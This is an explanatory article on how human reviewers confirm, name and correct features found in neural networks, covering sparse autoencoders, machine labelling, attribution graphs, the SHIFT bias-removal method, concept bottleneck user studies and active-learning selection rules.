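# Using limited human attention to confirm, name and correct the features found inside neural networks

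## How people come to be asked about a model's features

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some of its methods automatically break a network's internal activity into a very large number of parts, which researchers call features, without naming them. Somebody then has to work out what each feature responds to. Language models now draft most of these descriptions, and people confirm, name or correct some of the results. People can review only a few because a large model can have millions of features and each one takes time. Much of the evidence on how to spend that time comes from older work on labelling documents and images rather than model features.

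### Neurons, features and dictionaries

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In some layers, each number belongs to one neuron. A natural way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages on which its number is high and look for what they have in common, but often they share nothing obvious. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. It also cites an earlier example from an image model, a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

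The usual explanation is superposition. A network may benefit from representing more concepts than it has neurons. If only a few of those concepts appear in any one input, training can give each concept its own combination of neurons, and the combinations can overlap without much confusion. A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of activations, so on this account the meaningful unit is the direction, and a single neuron shows only parts of many directions. A feature is a unit found inside a network, either one neuron or a direction across many, that responds to some kind of input.

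A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the activations for one token, written as a vector x, and rewrites them as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Each d is a direction, each f(x) is the strength with which that feature is active on this token, and b is a constant offset. One half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths and sets any negative result to zero. The other half, the decoder, adds up the directions to rebuild x. In the basic version that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training minimises

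‖x − x̂‖² + α · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. With the first term alone, the SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything. The second term puts a price on activity, so that on any given token nearly all the strengths are zero. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse.

The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and researchers choose its size. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion data points from one layer of 512 neurons to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, then studied one of 4,096 in detail. Late in 2026, researchers argued again for using the neuron as the unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,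 Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons don't come with names either, so they need labels too.

### How a machine label comes about

Training an SAE doesn't attach meanings to its features. People or other models have to infer them afterwards, as *SAGE* (2025) points out. A machine label is a description of a feature written by a language model, usually from the feature's top-activating examples, the inputs on which it responds most strongly. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 in this way. Most of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

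Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024) turned the procedure into a pipeline for SAE features. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they gave a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the firing tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short interpretation. They then gave a language model the interpretation and new passages, and asked it to pick out the passages on which the feature fires. They estimated that writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

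The choice of passages affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give a clear description that misses the feature's weaker activity, while sampling evenly across all activation strengths can give one too vague to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combined up to ten top-activating examples with five more from each quarter of the activation range.

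A feature's label can be wrong in ways that its reader may not suspect. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature whose one-shot label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but which responded mainly to informal French. The paper's system proposes a label, writes test sentences that should and should not activate the feature, and revises the label. In two of the three language models tested, a revised label ranked first for roughly 80% of features. That result is weaker than it looks, because up to four revised labels were compared with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

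Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe features without showing a model any top-activating examples. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a language model trained for the purpose, and the model generates a description. In their best configuration, a machine judge found that the description agreed with the existing label for about half of a general test set, though the existing labels came from top-activating examples.

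### What an attribution graph shows

A label describes a feature across many inputs, while an attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced one output of a model, and by how much. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces its graphs with a prompt about a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", whose acronym the model completes with "DAG". The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on them, the candidate outputs, and error terms for what the features don't capture. The weight of an edge between two features is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the strength of the connection. In the graph for this prompt, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and meet in features that promote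 "DAG".

The full graph is too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but hundreds of nodes often remain. People then do much of the remaining work by hand, labelling the features and grouping those that play the same part on this prompt, such as three separate features for "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. In their experience, human labels were also generally more reliable than machine ones. The graph doesn't show why the model's attention moved information from one word to another, so a feature that matters mainly through attention can be missing from what people review.

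### Choosing what to ask

Active learning is an older field that deals with scarce human answers. When a person can label only a few of many items, the system chooses which ones to ask about instead of drawing them at random. *Active Learning Literature Survey*, by Settles, illustrates the gain with 400 artificial data points in two classes. A classifier trained on 30 randomly drawn labels reached 70% accuracy, but it reached 90% when the 30 labels went to the points it was least certain about. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, 30 labels gave 73% accuracy with random choice and 81% with the same uncertainty rule.

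Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, describe the current form of the active learning cycle. It starts with a few labels, then repeats querying, annotation and retraining until the budget (the human time or money available for answers) runs out or the model stops improving. A language model can now replace the annotator at any point in this cycle, or share the work. Active learning differs from ordinary labelling in having a procedure that picks the next item, which *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) describes as the most salient component of the set-up. For features, the equivalent is the selection rule, the formula or procedure that decides which feature a person sees next.

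Settles's figures come from classifying points and posts, where every answer retrained the classifier, which improved its guesses about all the remaining items. This matters when applying the figures to features, because a new name for one feature doesn't retrain the network under study. The name helps with other features only where something connects them, such as similar directions or a labelling model that made the same mistake on both.

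### One feature through the loop

The cycle for features has five steps: find the features, choose some of them, show a person evidence, collect an answer, and use the answer to update a name, an edit or the next choice. In an invented example, a company uses a language model to summarise documents, and feature 20,417 of an SAE for one of the model's layers fires on contract clauses.

Finding the feature takes no human attention beyond the initial setup. Training the SAE produces the direction, running the model over a large body of text identifies the passages that activate it, and a language model reads the strongest of these and labels the feature "legal language".

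A selection rule or a person then has to pick feature 20,417 out of the dictionary. A rule might select it because its label predicts its firing badly, or because it has a large effect on the summaries. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, distinguish machine-initiated interaction, where the system picks the item, from human-initiated interaction, where people pick whatever interests them from a larger set. An investigation of one bad output would usually be human-initiated, and such investigations are becoming more common. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models towards near-term safety work, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

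The annotator, who could be a crowdworker, a lawyer or a researcher, now sees ten top-activating passages, with the words on which the feature fires highlighted. They include "The tenant shall keep the premises in good repair" and "either party may terminate on thirty days' notice". The label "legal language" seems to fit these passages, but it seems less accurate when the screen also shows some weaker activations, such as a gym's rules for its members, and some legal writing on which the feature stays at zero, such as a court judgment and a news report of a trial.

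The annotator rejects the label and types "terms that bind or permit a party to an agreement". If the question had been a yes or no about only the top ten passages, the annotator might well have kept the old label, since contract clauses are legal language.

An answer is useful only if it changes the feature's name, the model's behavior or the order in which features are reviewed. The new name replaces the old one in the dictionary, so anyone who later finds feature 20,417 in an attribution graph will see it. The team may also decide on an edit, such as turning the feature down in summaries meant for tenants. And if "legal language" was too broad here, other features with the same machine label should be reviewed sooner.

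### Three queries and two kinds of correction

A query is a request for a person to confirm, supply or correct the name of one feature. To confirm a name, the annotator sees it beside the evidence and accepts or rejects it. A rejection shows that a name such as "legal language" is wrong but doesn't supply a replacement. To supply a name, the annotator sees only the evidence and writes a description, which takes more effort but isn't influenced by a machine's suggestion. To correct a name, the annotator reads the machine's description and replaces what is wrong with it, so the new wording is written with the machine's version already in mind.

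A person can correct either a feature's name or the value it takes on a single input. Suppose a parent feeds the summariser a joke contract about a child's bedtime. Feature 20,417 fires strongly, and the summary comes out in stiff legal prose. The name is right, because the feature does respond to terms of an agreement, but the parent wants a lower value on this one document. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make such a change by raising or lowering one strength in the SAE's output, having the decoder rebuild the activations from the altered list, and replacing the model's original activations with the rebuilt ones.

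Changing the values of features inside a model can change its output. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and reversed the sign of the features that carried the final 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. They were testing an attribution graph and deliberately produced a wrong answer. The result shows that setting a feature's value on one input has a causal effect. It leaves open whether an annotator would know which value to set.

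The two corrections also differ in how much attention they need. One answer is enough to label a feature for every later input, but its value has to be corrected again for each new joke contract. An edit can be permanent, as in EluciDebug, an email sorter described by Teso and colleagues. Its users changed how much a given word counted towards "work" or "personal", which affected all later messages. But a permanent edit to feature 20,417 would also affect the real contracts.

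People who work with a concept bottleneck model normally correct values. The model is a classifier that first predicts human-defined concepts and then predicts the class from them. A bird classifier might predict "red beak" for a photograph, and a person who sees that the beak is yellow can correct this before the model predicts the species. The concept is named before training, so nobody has to work out what the unit means. Results from these classifiers are therefore relevant to correcting a feature's value, but provide very little evidence about how well people name a feature that an SAE has found.

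## Naming, confirming and correcting: what people are asked and how well they do it

Researchers can compare each of an annotator's answers with a recorded label only when the concepts were defined in advance, as in a concept bottleneck model. The features that training produces have no such labels, so researchers have to evaluate the answers in other ways. They can check whether people who name the same features agree, or whether a classifier improves after people choose which features to remove from it.

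### Five people name the parts of a bird classifier

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to name what an image classifier responded to in photographs of birds. The layer they studied had 4,096 units, too many to review. For each of 12 species, the researchers trained a small extra network that compresses the layer's values into five units and rebuilds the classifier's score for the species as a weighted sum of the five. Accuracy on the 12 species stayed the same or, in one case, rose slightly. The training didn't specify what the five units should mean, so the units needed names, just as SAE features do.

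For each photograph, the researchers kept the smallest set of units that supplied at least 90% of the positive evidence for the species. This left an average of one to three units per photograph, and about 1,500 unit-photograph pairs in all. For each pair, they drew an activation map, a heat map over the photograph that marks the region the unit responded to.

The annotators saw all the maps for one species together, with no sign of which unit each map came from. They sorted the maps into groups and named each group, and they could leave any map out. Earlier studies had found that people label more efficiently when they can compare many examples at once. The screen showed no machine labels, so the annotators came up with the names themselves.

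For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. For most maps, either all five people gave a name or none did, so more annotators would have added few names. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a patch of background. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few lookalikes to form a group, since the instructions ruled out groups of one or two images. A larger set of photographs could provide enough lookalikes. The background maps are worth knowing about even without a name, because they may mean that the classifier relies on something other than the bird.

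Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured agreement between each pair of annotators by matching one person's groups to the other's. When each group could match only one of the other person's groups, an average of 78% of the maps that both people had named fell into matching groups. Agreement rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's, as when one annotator has a single group for wings and another separates open wings from the rest of the body. Under one-to-one matching, agreement ranged from an average of 69% for the mallard and the common tern to 96% for the red-winged blackbird.

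These percentages are not corrected for chance. If two people each put nearly all the maps into one group, they will agree on most of them whatever they were thinking. One annotator's names, for example, explained 88% of the black-capped vireo photographs by "eye" alone.

The annotators agreed less about names. Among the strictly matched groups, the two names meant the same thing for 57% of the maps, even though the researchers accepted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. The figure rose to 98% when they also accepted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". That test is generous, but it suggests that people mostly looked at the same region but described it at different levels of detail. Such differences make a dictionary of features harder to search, because someone who looks up "wing" may miss a feature that another annotator filed under "body".

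The study also tested whether a single name fit each unit, and usually it didn't. Depending on the annotator, only 48% to 58% of the named maps belonged to the most common group for their unit, so one name per unit would have been wrong about half the time. Five units per species is a very small dictionary, and a large SAE may divide things more finely. But if the form has room for only one name, an annotator can't report that a feature responds to two things.

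### Free descriptions first, a fixed list afterwards

One way to deal with inconsistent wording is to settle the vocabulary halfway through annotation. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) did this in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* for the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. In open annotation, an annotator looked at images that strongly activated each feature, with the relevant regions marked, and described the feature freely. The next step was to merge labels that meant the same thing, split those that covered two different things, and add any that were missing. In closed annotation, the annotator went through the features again and assigned labels from the revised list. The last two steps could repeat until the list stopped changing.

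The closed step allowed several labels per feature, which avoids the problem of giving each feature only one name. Two of CaffeNet's features responded to fur, for instance, but one or the other also responded to rubber tyres or fine cell patterns. Allowing several labels requires a second pass through all the features, and the resulting labels can still mislead people. Two features with labels for rubber tyres and rounded shapes were active on a photograph of a cassette player, apparently because of its loudspeakers. Kuwajima and colleagues suspected that people couldn't connect those labels with a cassette player.

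Crowdworkers assessed the labels using 320 photographs from 32 categories. For each photograph, 20 workers judged whether the labels of up to three active features were relevant to all or part of the image. For the second question, 20 workers who could not see the image judged whether an object that fitted the labels would belong to the predicted category. The workers gave 12,800 answers in total, and 75% of answers to the first question and 70% of answers to the second were positive.

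Those figures are hard to interpret because all 12,800 answers were about only the real labels. Many labels also offered alternatives, such as "animals, furs or brown", which a worker could approve if any part of the photograph was brown. Mixing in a few deliberately false labels would have shown how often workers approved wrong labels.

### Sixty-seven judgements about a biography classifier

People can also judge a feature without giving it a name for others to use. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person decides whether each feature is relevant to a classifier's task. This is similar to confirming a name because the answer is yes or no, but the person is judging the feature's role instead of a proposed name.

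Their example was a classifier that reads short biographies and predicts whether the subject is a professor or a nurse. They deliberately trained it on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier can do well on such data by detecting gender, profession or both. They wanted theirs to use profession, without any labelled examples that separate it from gender.

SHIFT starts by finding the features that the classifier's decisions depend on. The classifier takes its input from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the researchers had trained SAEs on many parts of that model. The effect of a feature on one biography is

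effect = m(feature set to zero) − m(feature left alone)

where m is −log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Measuring this for every feature would require a separate run each time, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, averaged them over biographies and kept the features above a threshold. Sixty-seven remained.

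Next, the researchers inspected all 67 features by hand. For each, they looked at the words and passages that activated it most strongly, and at the words that became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. Another responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, and they marked it for removal. They judged 55 irrelevant to the task and kept the other 12.

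They then set the 55 features to zero wherever they occurred. As an optional last step, they retrained the final linear classifier on the same biased data. The table gives the results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts the subject's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest profession accuracy.

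| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

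The fourth row shows the comparison with ground truth, for which the researchers used the balanced data and its gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Human judgement matched this label-based selection on overall accuracy and did better on the worst group, so the label-based rule is not a true upper limit. It ranks features by one estimated effect, and the number 55 came from the human reviewers.

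Marks and colleagues also tried a classifier that could use only 20 keywords chosen in advance, such as "hospital" and "dissertation". Its accuracy was 83.3% on profession and 67.7% on the worst group. Reviewing features the model had learned worked better here than guessing the right concepts beforehand. The researchers could not review neurons instead, because they could interpret essentially none of them.

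This is the best evidence so far that a modest number of human judgements about features can repair a model, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the judgements themselves, and they knew that gender was the problem because they had built the data set. Gender is also easy to spot in a list of activating words. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, so the harder part was recognising the 12 to keep.

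The features were also unusually clear. In the same paper, annotators described a set of features and neurons and rated the interpretability of each from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, random SAE features 52.8, and the 30 SAE features with the largest effects on the biography task 81.5. A reviewer who works through a dictionary at random should expect features that are much harder to interpret than those the SHIFT reviewers had.

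These annotators were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited through an online channel. Marks and colleagues expected answers from the general public to vary more. Even these researchers often described a feature by subject, such as "text about politics", when it actually responded to a grammatical form, such as plural nouns.

### Letting a language model answer instead

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human reviewer in SHIFT with a machine judge. Their purpose was to compare SAEs: a good one should let the judge remove gender without damaging the prediction of profession. They scored each SAE by

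score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − original accuracy)

where the best possible accuracy comes from a classifier trained directly on the right labels. On the figures from the human experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

The judge was the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, it was given five top-activating passages and the five words that the feature promoted most. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to each concept. It often gave a 0 to related features, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a sign of a connection. They also labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at where the judge disagreed and revised its instructions. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judge and the human labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. These values are moderate,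 since kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They are probably too high, because the researchers had revised the instructions to reduce disagreement.

Karvonen and colleagues then found that they could often leave out the judge. SAE scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81. This supports omitting the judge when the aim is to rank SAEs. It is much weaker evidence for omitting it when repairing a particular classifier, because two procedures can rank SAEs similarly while disagreeing about many individual features. Their fastest version also picks features with a classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal, which requires labels for that signal that the original method was designed not to need.

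The judge-free approach made a much larger comparison possible. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs, including this one, which they called Spurious Correlation Removal. They removed between 5 and 500 features and focused on 20, which they considered a practical number for a person to analyse. For most SAE designs, removing a fixed number of features worked less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrow features, so removing 20 eliminates less of it. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size.

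If that explanation is right, the choice of SAE affects how much a reviewer can achieve in a given time. Twenty correct judgements could remove most of an unwanted concept from a small dictionary but only a fraction of it from a large one.

### Correcting values in concept bottleneck models

When Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, they simulated human corrections by replacing wrong concept values with true ones, which made the models more accurate. Later user studies tested whether people would make the same corrections.

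*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. In one, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that was right on 70% of them. In the other, 104 lay participants played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves, and half of them could change its concept values. Some had an accurate model and others had one the researchers had deliberately weakened. Both studies used sliders, so a participant could set a concept anywhere between absent and present.

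Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two online studies with 705 people in total for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first, 363 participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and requests for a reply. In the second, 342 participants told two species of sparrow apart, using visible features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of help, and the table shows how often the participants' own answers were right.

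| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the gain came from having a model's help, and letting people change concepts added almost nothing to showing them. In the email study, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from each other. In the sparrow study, the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the predicted class.

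Many participants never made a correction. Among those in Bogani's studies who could change concepts, 36% never did so in the email task and 35% never did so in the sparrow task. Furby and colleagues found even less use of the option. Five of the 12 experts in their dermatology study and 29 of the 52 eligible Blackjack players never touched a slider. Two of the experts made almost 60 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study.

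The people who did make changes had some ability to find errors, but they left most errors uncorrected. Bogani and colleagues compared each displayed concept with its recorded label. Participants in the email study changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones. For the sparrows, where anyone can check for a striped chest by looking, the figures were 33% and 5%.

These rates can make the corrections look more accurate than they were, because most displayed values are usually correct. At the rates from the email study, if one value in ten were wrong, about four out of five changes would fall on values that were already correct.

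People change values to see how the model reacts, as well as to correct it. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the participant moved a concept once, to nearly 0 or nearly 1, and treated everything else as exploration, which is a rough division. About half of the experts' changes were corrections. Among Blackjack players, 11 of 84 changes were corrections with the accurate model and 72 of 159 with the weakened one, so people corrected more when there was more to correct. Bogani and colleagues point out that a slider makes little sense for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten, and that its middle positions may have confused people.

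Correcting a model's concepts didn't reliably correct its answers. In Furby's studies, people's changes mostly made the concept values more accurate (except with the accurate Blackjack model), but the final predictions mostly didn't improve. Only 14 of the experts' 93 changes altered the diagnosis, and only 29 of the players' 243 changes altered the suggested move. A person may fix a concept that the model gives little weight to.

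Participants could also gain by understanding the model better, even when its prediction stayed the same, but the results depended on the task. Among Blackjack players with the weakened model and no extra heat maps, those who made changes chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for those who could have made changes but didn't. With the accurate model, the figures were 84% for those who made changes and 87% for those who didn't. Across all players, making changes had no statistically significant effect.

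Bogani and colleagues found a clearer benefit from changing concepts with the sparrows. Participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. Participants who made at least one change during the task had an overall accuracy of 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the predicted class. With the emails, accuracy was about the same whether participants changed a concept (82%) or not (83%).

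People who use the controls may already be more careful, which could explain the benefit. Bogani and colleagues reply that people also chose whether to use the controls in the email study, and those who did use them did no better. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since care may help more in a task where looking closely reveals the answer. Bogani and colleagues recommend interactive concepts when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. Their two studies differed in both respects, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

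Agreement with the model also differed when people made changes, though not in a consistent direction. Dermatology experts who made no changes during the study agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of images, which is more often than the model was right. On images where experts did make a change, they had agreed with the model's initial diagnosis only 66% of the time before making it. Disagreement may well have prompted the changes, so this doesn't show that the controls made anyone more sceptical. In Blackjack, agreement was higher when players made changes, and with the accurate model it rose without any gain in accuracy.

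### What each kind of answer is worth

The studies measure success in different ways, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the studies show what each kind of answer requires and how far its effects extend.

| | Naming | Judging relevance | Correcting a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the units | Learned by a network | Learned by a network | Defined in advance |
| Human work in the main study | Sorting about 1,500 maps per person | 67 judgements in total | About 7 to 10 changes per person, with 60 values on display |
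| Evidence of reliability | 78% agreement on groups, 57% on words | Profession accuracy up from 61.9% to 88.5% | 22% and 33% of wrong values changed |
| What the answer affects | Every later use of the feature | One classifier, on all inputs | One input |

Judging relevance saves less effort than the yes-or-no format suggests. The SHIFT reviewers still had to read passages and work out what each feature did. They didn't have to find words that other people would understand and use in the same way, which is where the bird annotators disagreed most. Someone who names a feature "wing" and someone who names it "open wing" would probably agree on whether a bird classifier should use it.

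However, a judgement of relevance applies to only one task. The feature for female-related words is irrelevant to telling nurses from professors, but a system that chooses pronouns may need it. Without a good name for the feature, a second team would have to go back to the passages and review it again. Naming is therefore worth the extra work for features that keep turning up in different investigations, as long as the name is right, because a wrong name misleads every team that relies on it.

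Removing a unit everywhere can also work when the concepts are defined in advance. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which people chose concepts to remove from a classifier after the data had changed. Their choices worked better than random removal and only slightly worse than retraining the model or using an automatic search. In both this experiment and SHIFT, each decision applied to every later input, so a few good answers were enough to improve the model.

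Correcting the value of an SAE feature would probably be harder than anything the participants in these studies did. They had a short list of clearly named concepts, most of which were either present or absent. An SAE feature has a strength with no familiar unit, and its name may be a machine-generated label that nobody has checked. A parent reading a model's summary of a joke bedtime contract can see that it is too stiff, but has no way of knowing whether the feature for binding terms should be at 4.0 or 0.5.

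## Ranking features by how much an answer would change

The SHIFT reviewers could judge all 67 features on their list, but a dictionary can hold millions, so most reviewers need a rule for choosing which to review. The simplest rule is to ask about whatever is most in doubt. Other rules also estimate what the answer would change and how long it would take to get. Researchers developed nearly all of these rules for documents, images and predefined concepts, so we are inferring from other tasks that they would work for choosing SAE features.

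### Doubt and the value of an answer

Uncertainty sampling is the standard rule for asking about whatever is most in doubt. As Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, describe it, the system ranks the unlabelled items by how unsure its classifier is about each one, and a person labels the item at the top. A common measure of doubt is entropy:

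H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability the classifier gives to answer y. For a yes-or-no question, H is 1 when both answers are equally likely, about 0.47 when one has a probability of 90%, and about 0.08 at 99%.

This rule costs almost nothing to compute, but it takes no account of whether the answer matters. Decision theory has a measure that does, called the value of information:

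value of asking = expected result of deciding after the answer − expected result of deciding now − cost of asking

Suppose the team with the contract summariser is considering switching off two features. The first feature's label is as likely to be wrong as right. Switching the feature off would improve the summaries by 1 point if the label is right and worsen them by 1 point if it is wrong. If the team decides now, the expected gain is zero. If it has a person check the label first, it can switch the feature off only when the label is right, which gives an average gain of 0.5 points.

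The second label has an 80% chance of being right, but more depends on it: switching the feature off gains 10 points if the label is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. Deciding now gives an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points. Asking first gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. The answer is therefore worth 6 points, twelve times as much as the answer about the first feature, even though the second label is less in doubt. If each question costs 1 point of effort, the first isn't worth asking. (All of this assumes an annotator who is always right. Mistakes would make both answers worth less.)

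In active learning, the result that matters is usually a classifier's accuracy. Herde and colleagues describe expected error reduction, which retrains the classifier once for every possible answer to every possible question, estimates the error each time, and picks the question with the lowest expected error. With 1,000 items and two possible answers, the classifier must be retrained 2,000 times before anyone answers a question. Most practical rules are shortcuts that avoid this retraining.

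### Asking about words instead of documents

Active learning systems usually ask a person to label a whole example, but some older ones also asked about its parts. Researchers in this area also call these parts features, but they are properties of the input, mostly words, rather than units inside a network.

Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, built such a system for sorting documents by topic. In each round, the annotator labels one document, then marks which of ten words or phrases would help to recognise the topic. The system multiplies the counts of the marked words by 10 to make the classifier rely on them more.

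The researchers first checked whether people could pick out useful words. For five topics, they compared people's choices with the 20 most informative words, as measured on the full set of labelled documents. On average, 58% of the words people marked were among the 20, and people found 65% of the 20. For a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, the figures were 35% and 38%. People took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. Agreement between annotators was substantial (kappa 0.68).

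People could sometimes judge words well even when they couldn't judge the documents. One annotator with no background in finance often confused articles about company earnings with articles about acquisitions, but still found 14 of the 20 useful words for the earnings topic, with five false alarms. However, an annotator passed over "ct" because she didn't realise it stood for "cents" until she had read some of the articles.

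Raghavan and colleagues then replayed the recorded judgements in simulations. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. After seven labelled documents, the word judgements raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.60 for telling baseball from hockey, from 0.61 to 0.73 for earnings, and from 0.04 to 0.60 for news about Hurricane Mitch. In the hurricane task, asking about words after the first ten rounds added little, because the useful words tended to come up early.

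These comparisons count documents, though, and leave out the time spent judging words. At the measured speeds, judging ten words takes about twice as long as labelling one document, so an annotator who labels seven documents and judges ten words with each could have labelled up to about 20 documents instead. With 22 documents and no word judgements, the classifier did slightly or clearly better on four of the five topics than with seven documents and the word judgements. The exception was Hurricane Mitch, where F1 was still only 0.08 with 22 documents and no word judgements. By this rough estimate, asking about words was worth the time mainly where the classifier would otherwise have learned almost nothing.

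Three years later, *Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum) compared methods by annotation time. The classifiers divided apartment advertisements into fields such as rent and contact details, and research references into fields such as author and title. The annotator could say that a word such as "call" indicates the contact field, or skip the word. In preliminary tests, labelling a word took 4 seconds and skipping one took 2, while labelling text directly took 0.7 seconds per token.

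Ideally, they would have ranked each word by its expected information gain:

gain = average over possible answers of (model uncertainty now − model uncertainty after that answer)

This has the same problem as expected error reduction, since every possible answer requires retraining. One of their shortcuts was to add up the classifier's entropy at every place where a word occurs. That total favours common words, while the average entropy favours rare ones, so they also tried a compromise:

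weighted uncertainty = log(number of occurrences) × average entropy where the word occurs

The table shows accuracy averaged over ten simulated minutes of annotation.

| What the annotator labels | How the system chooses | Advertisements | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | At random | 48.1% | 75.9% |
| Whole texts | Uncertainty | 51.7% | 76.0% |
| Words | At random | 59.0% | 77.6% |
| Words | Most frequent first | 66.5% | 68.6% |
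| Words | Total uncertainty | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| Words | Weighted uncertainty | 71.6% | 80.3% |

For the advertisements, switching from labeling whole texts to labeling words helped more than any change to the rule for choosing whole texts. For the references, only weighted uncertainty, out of the three rules for choosing words, beat random choice. Druck and colleagues found that the uncertainty rules started with common words, which the simulated annotator often had to skip.

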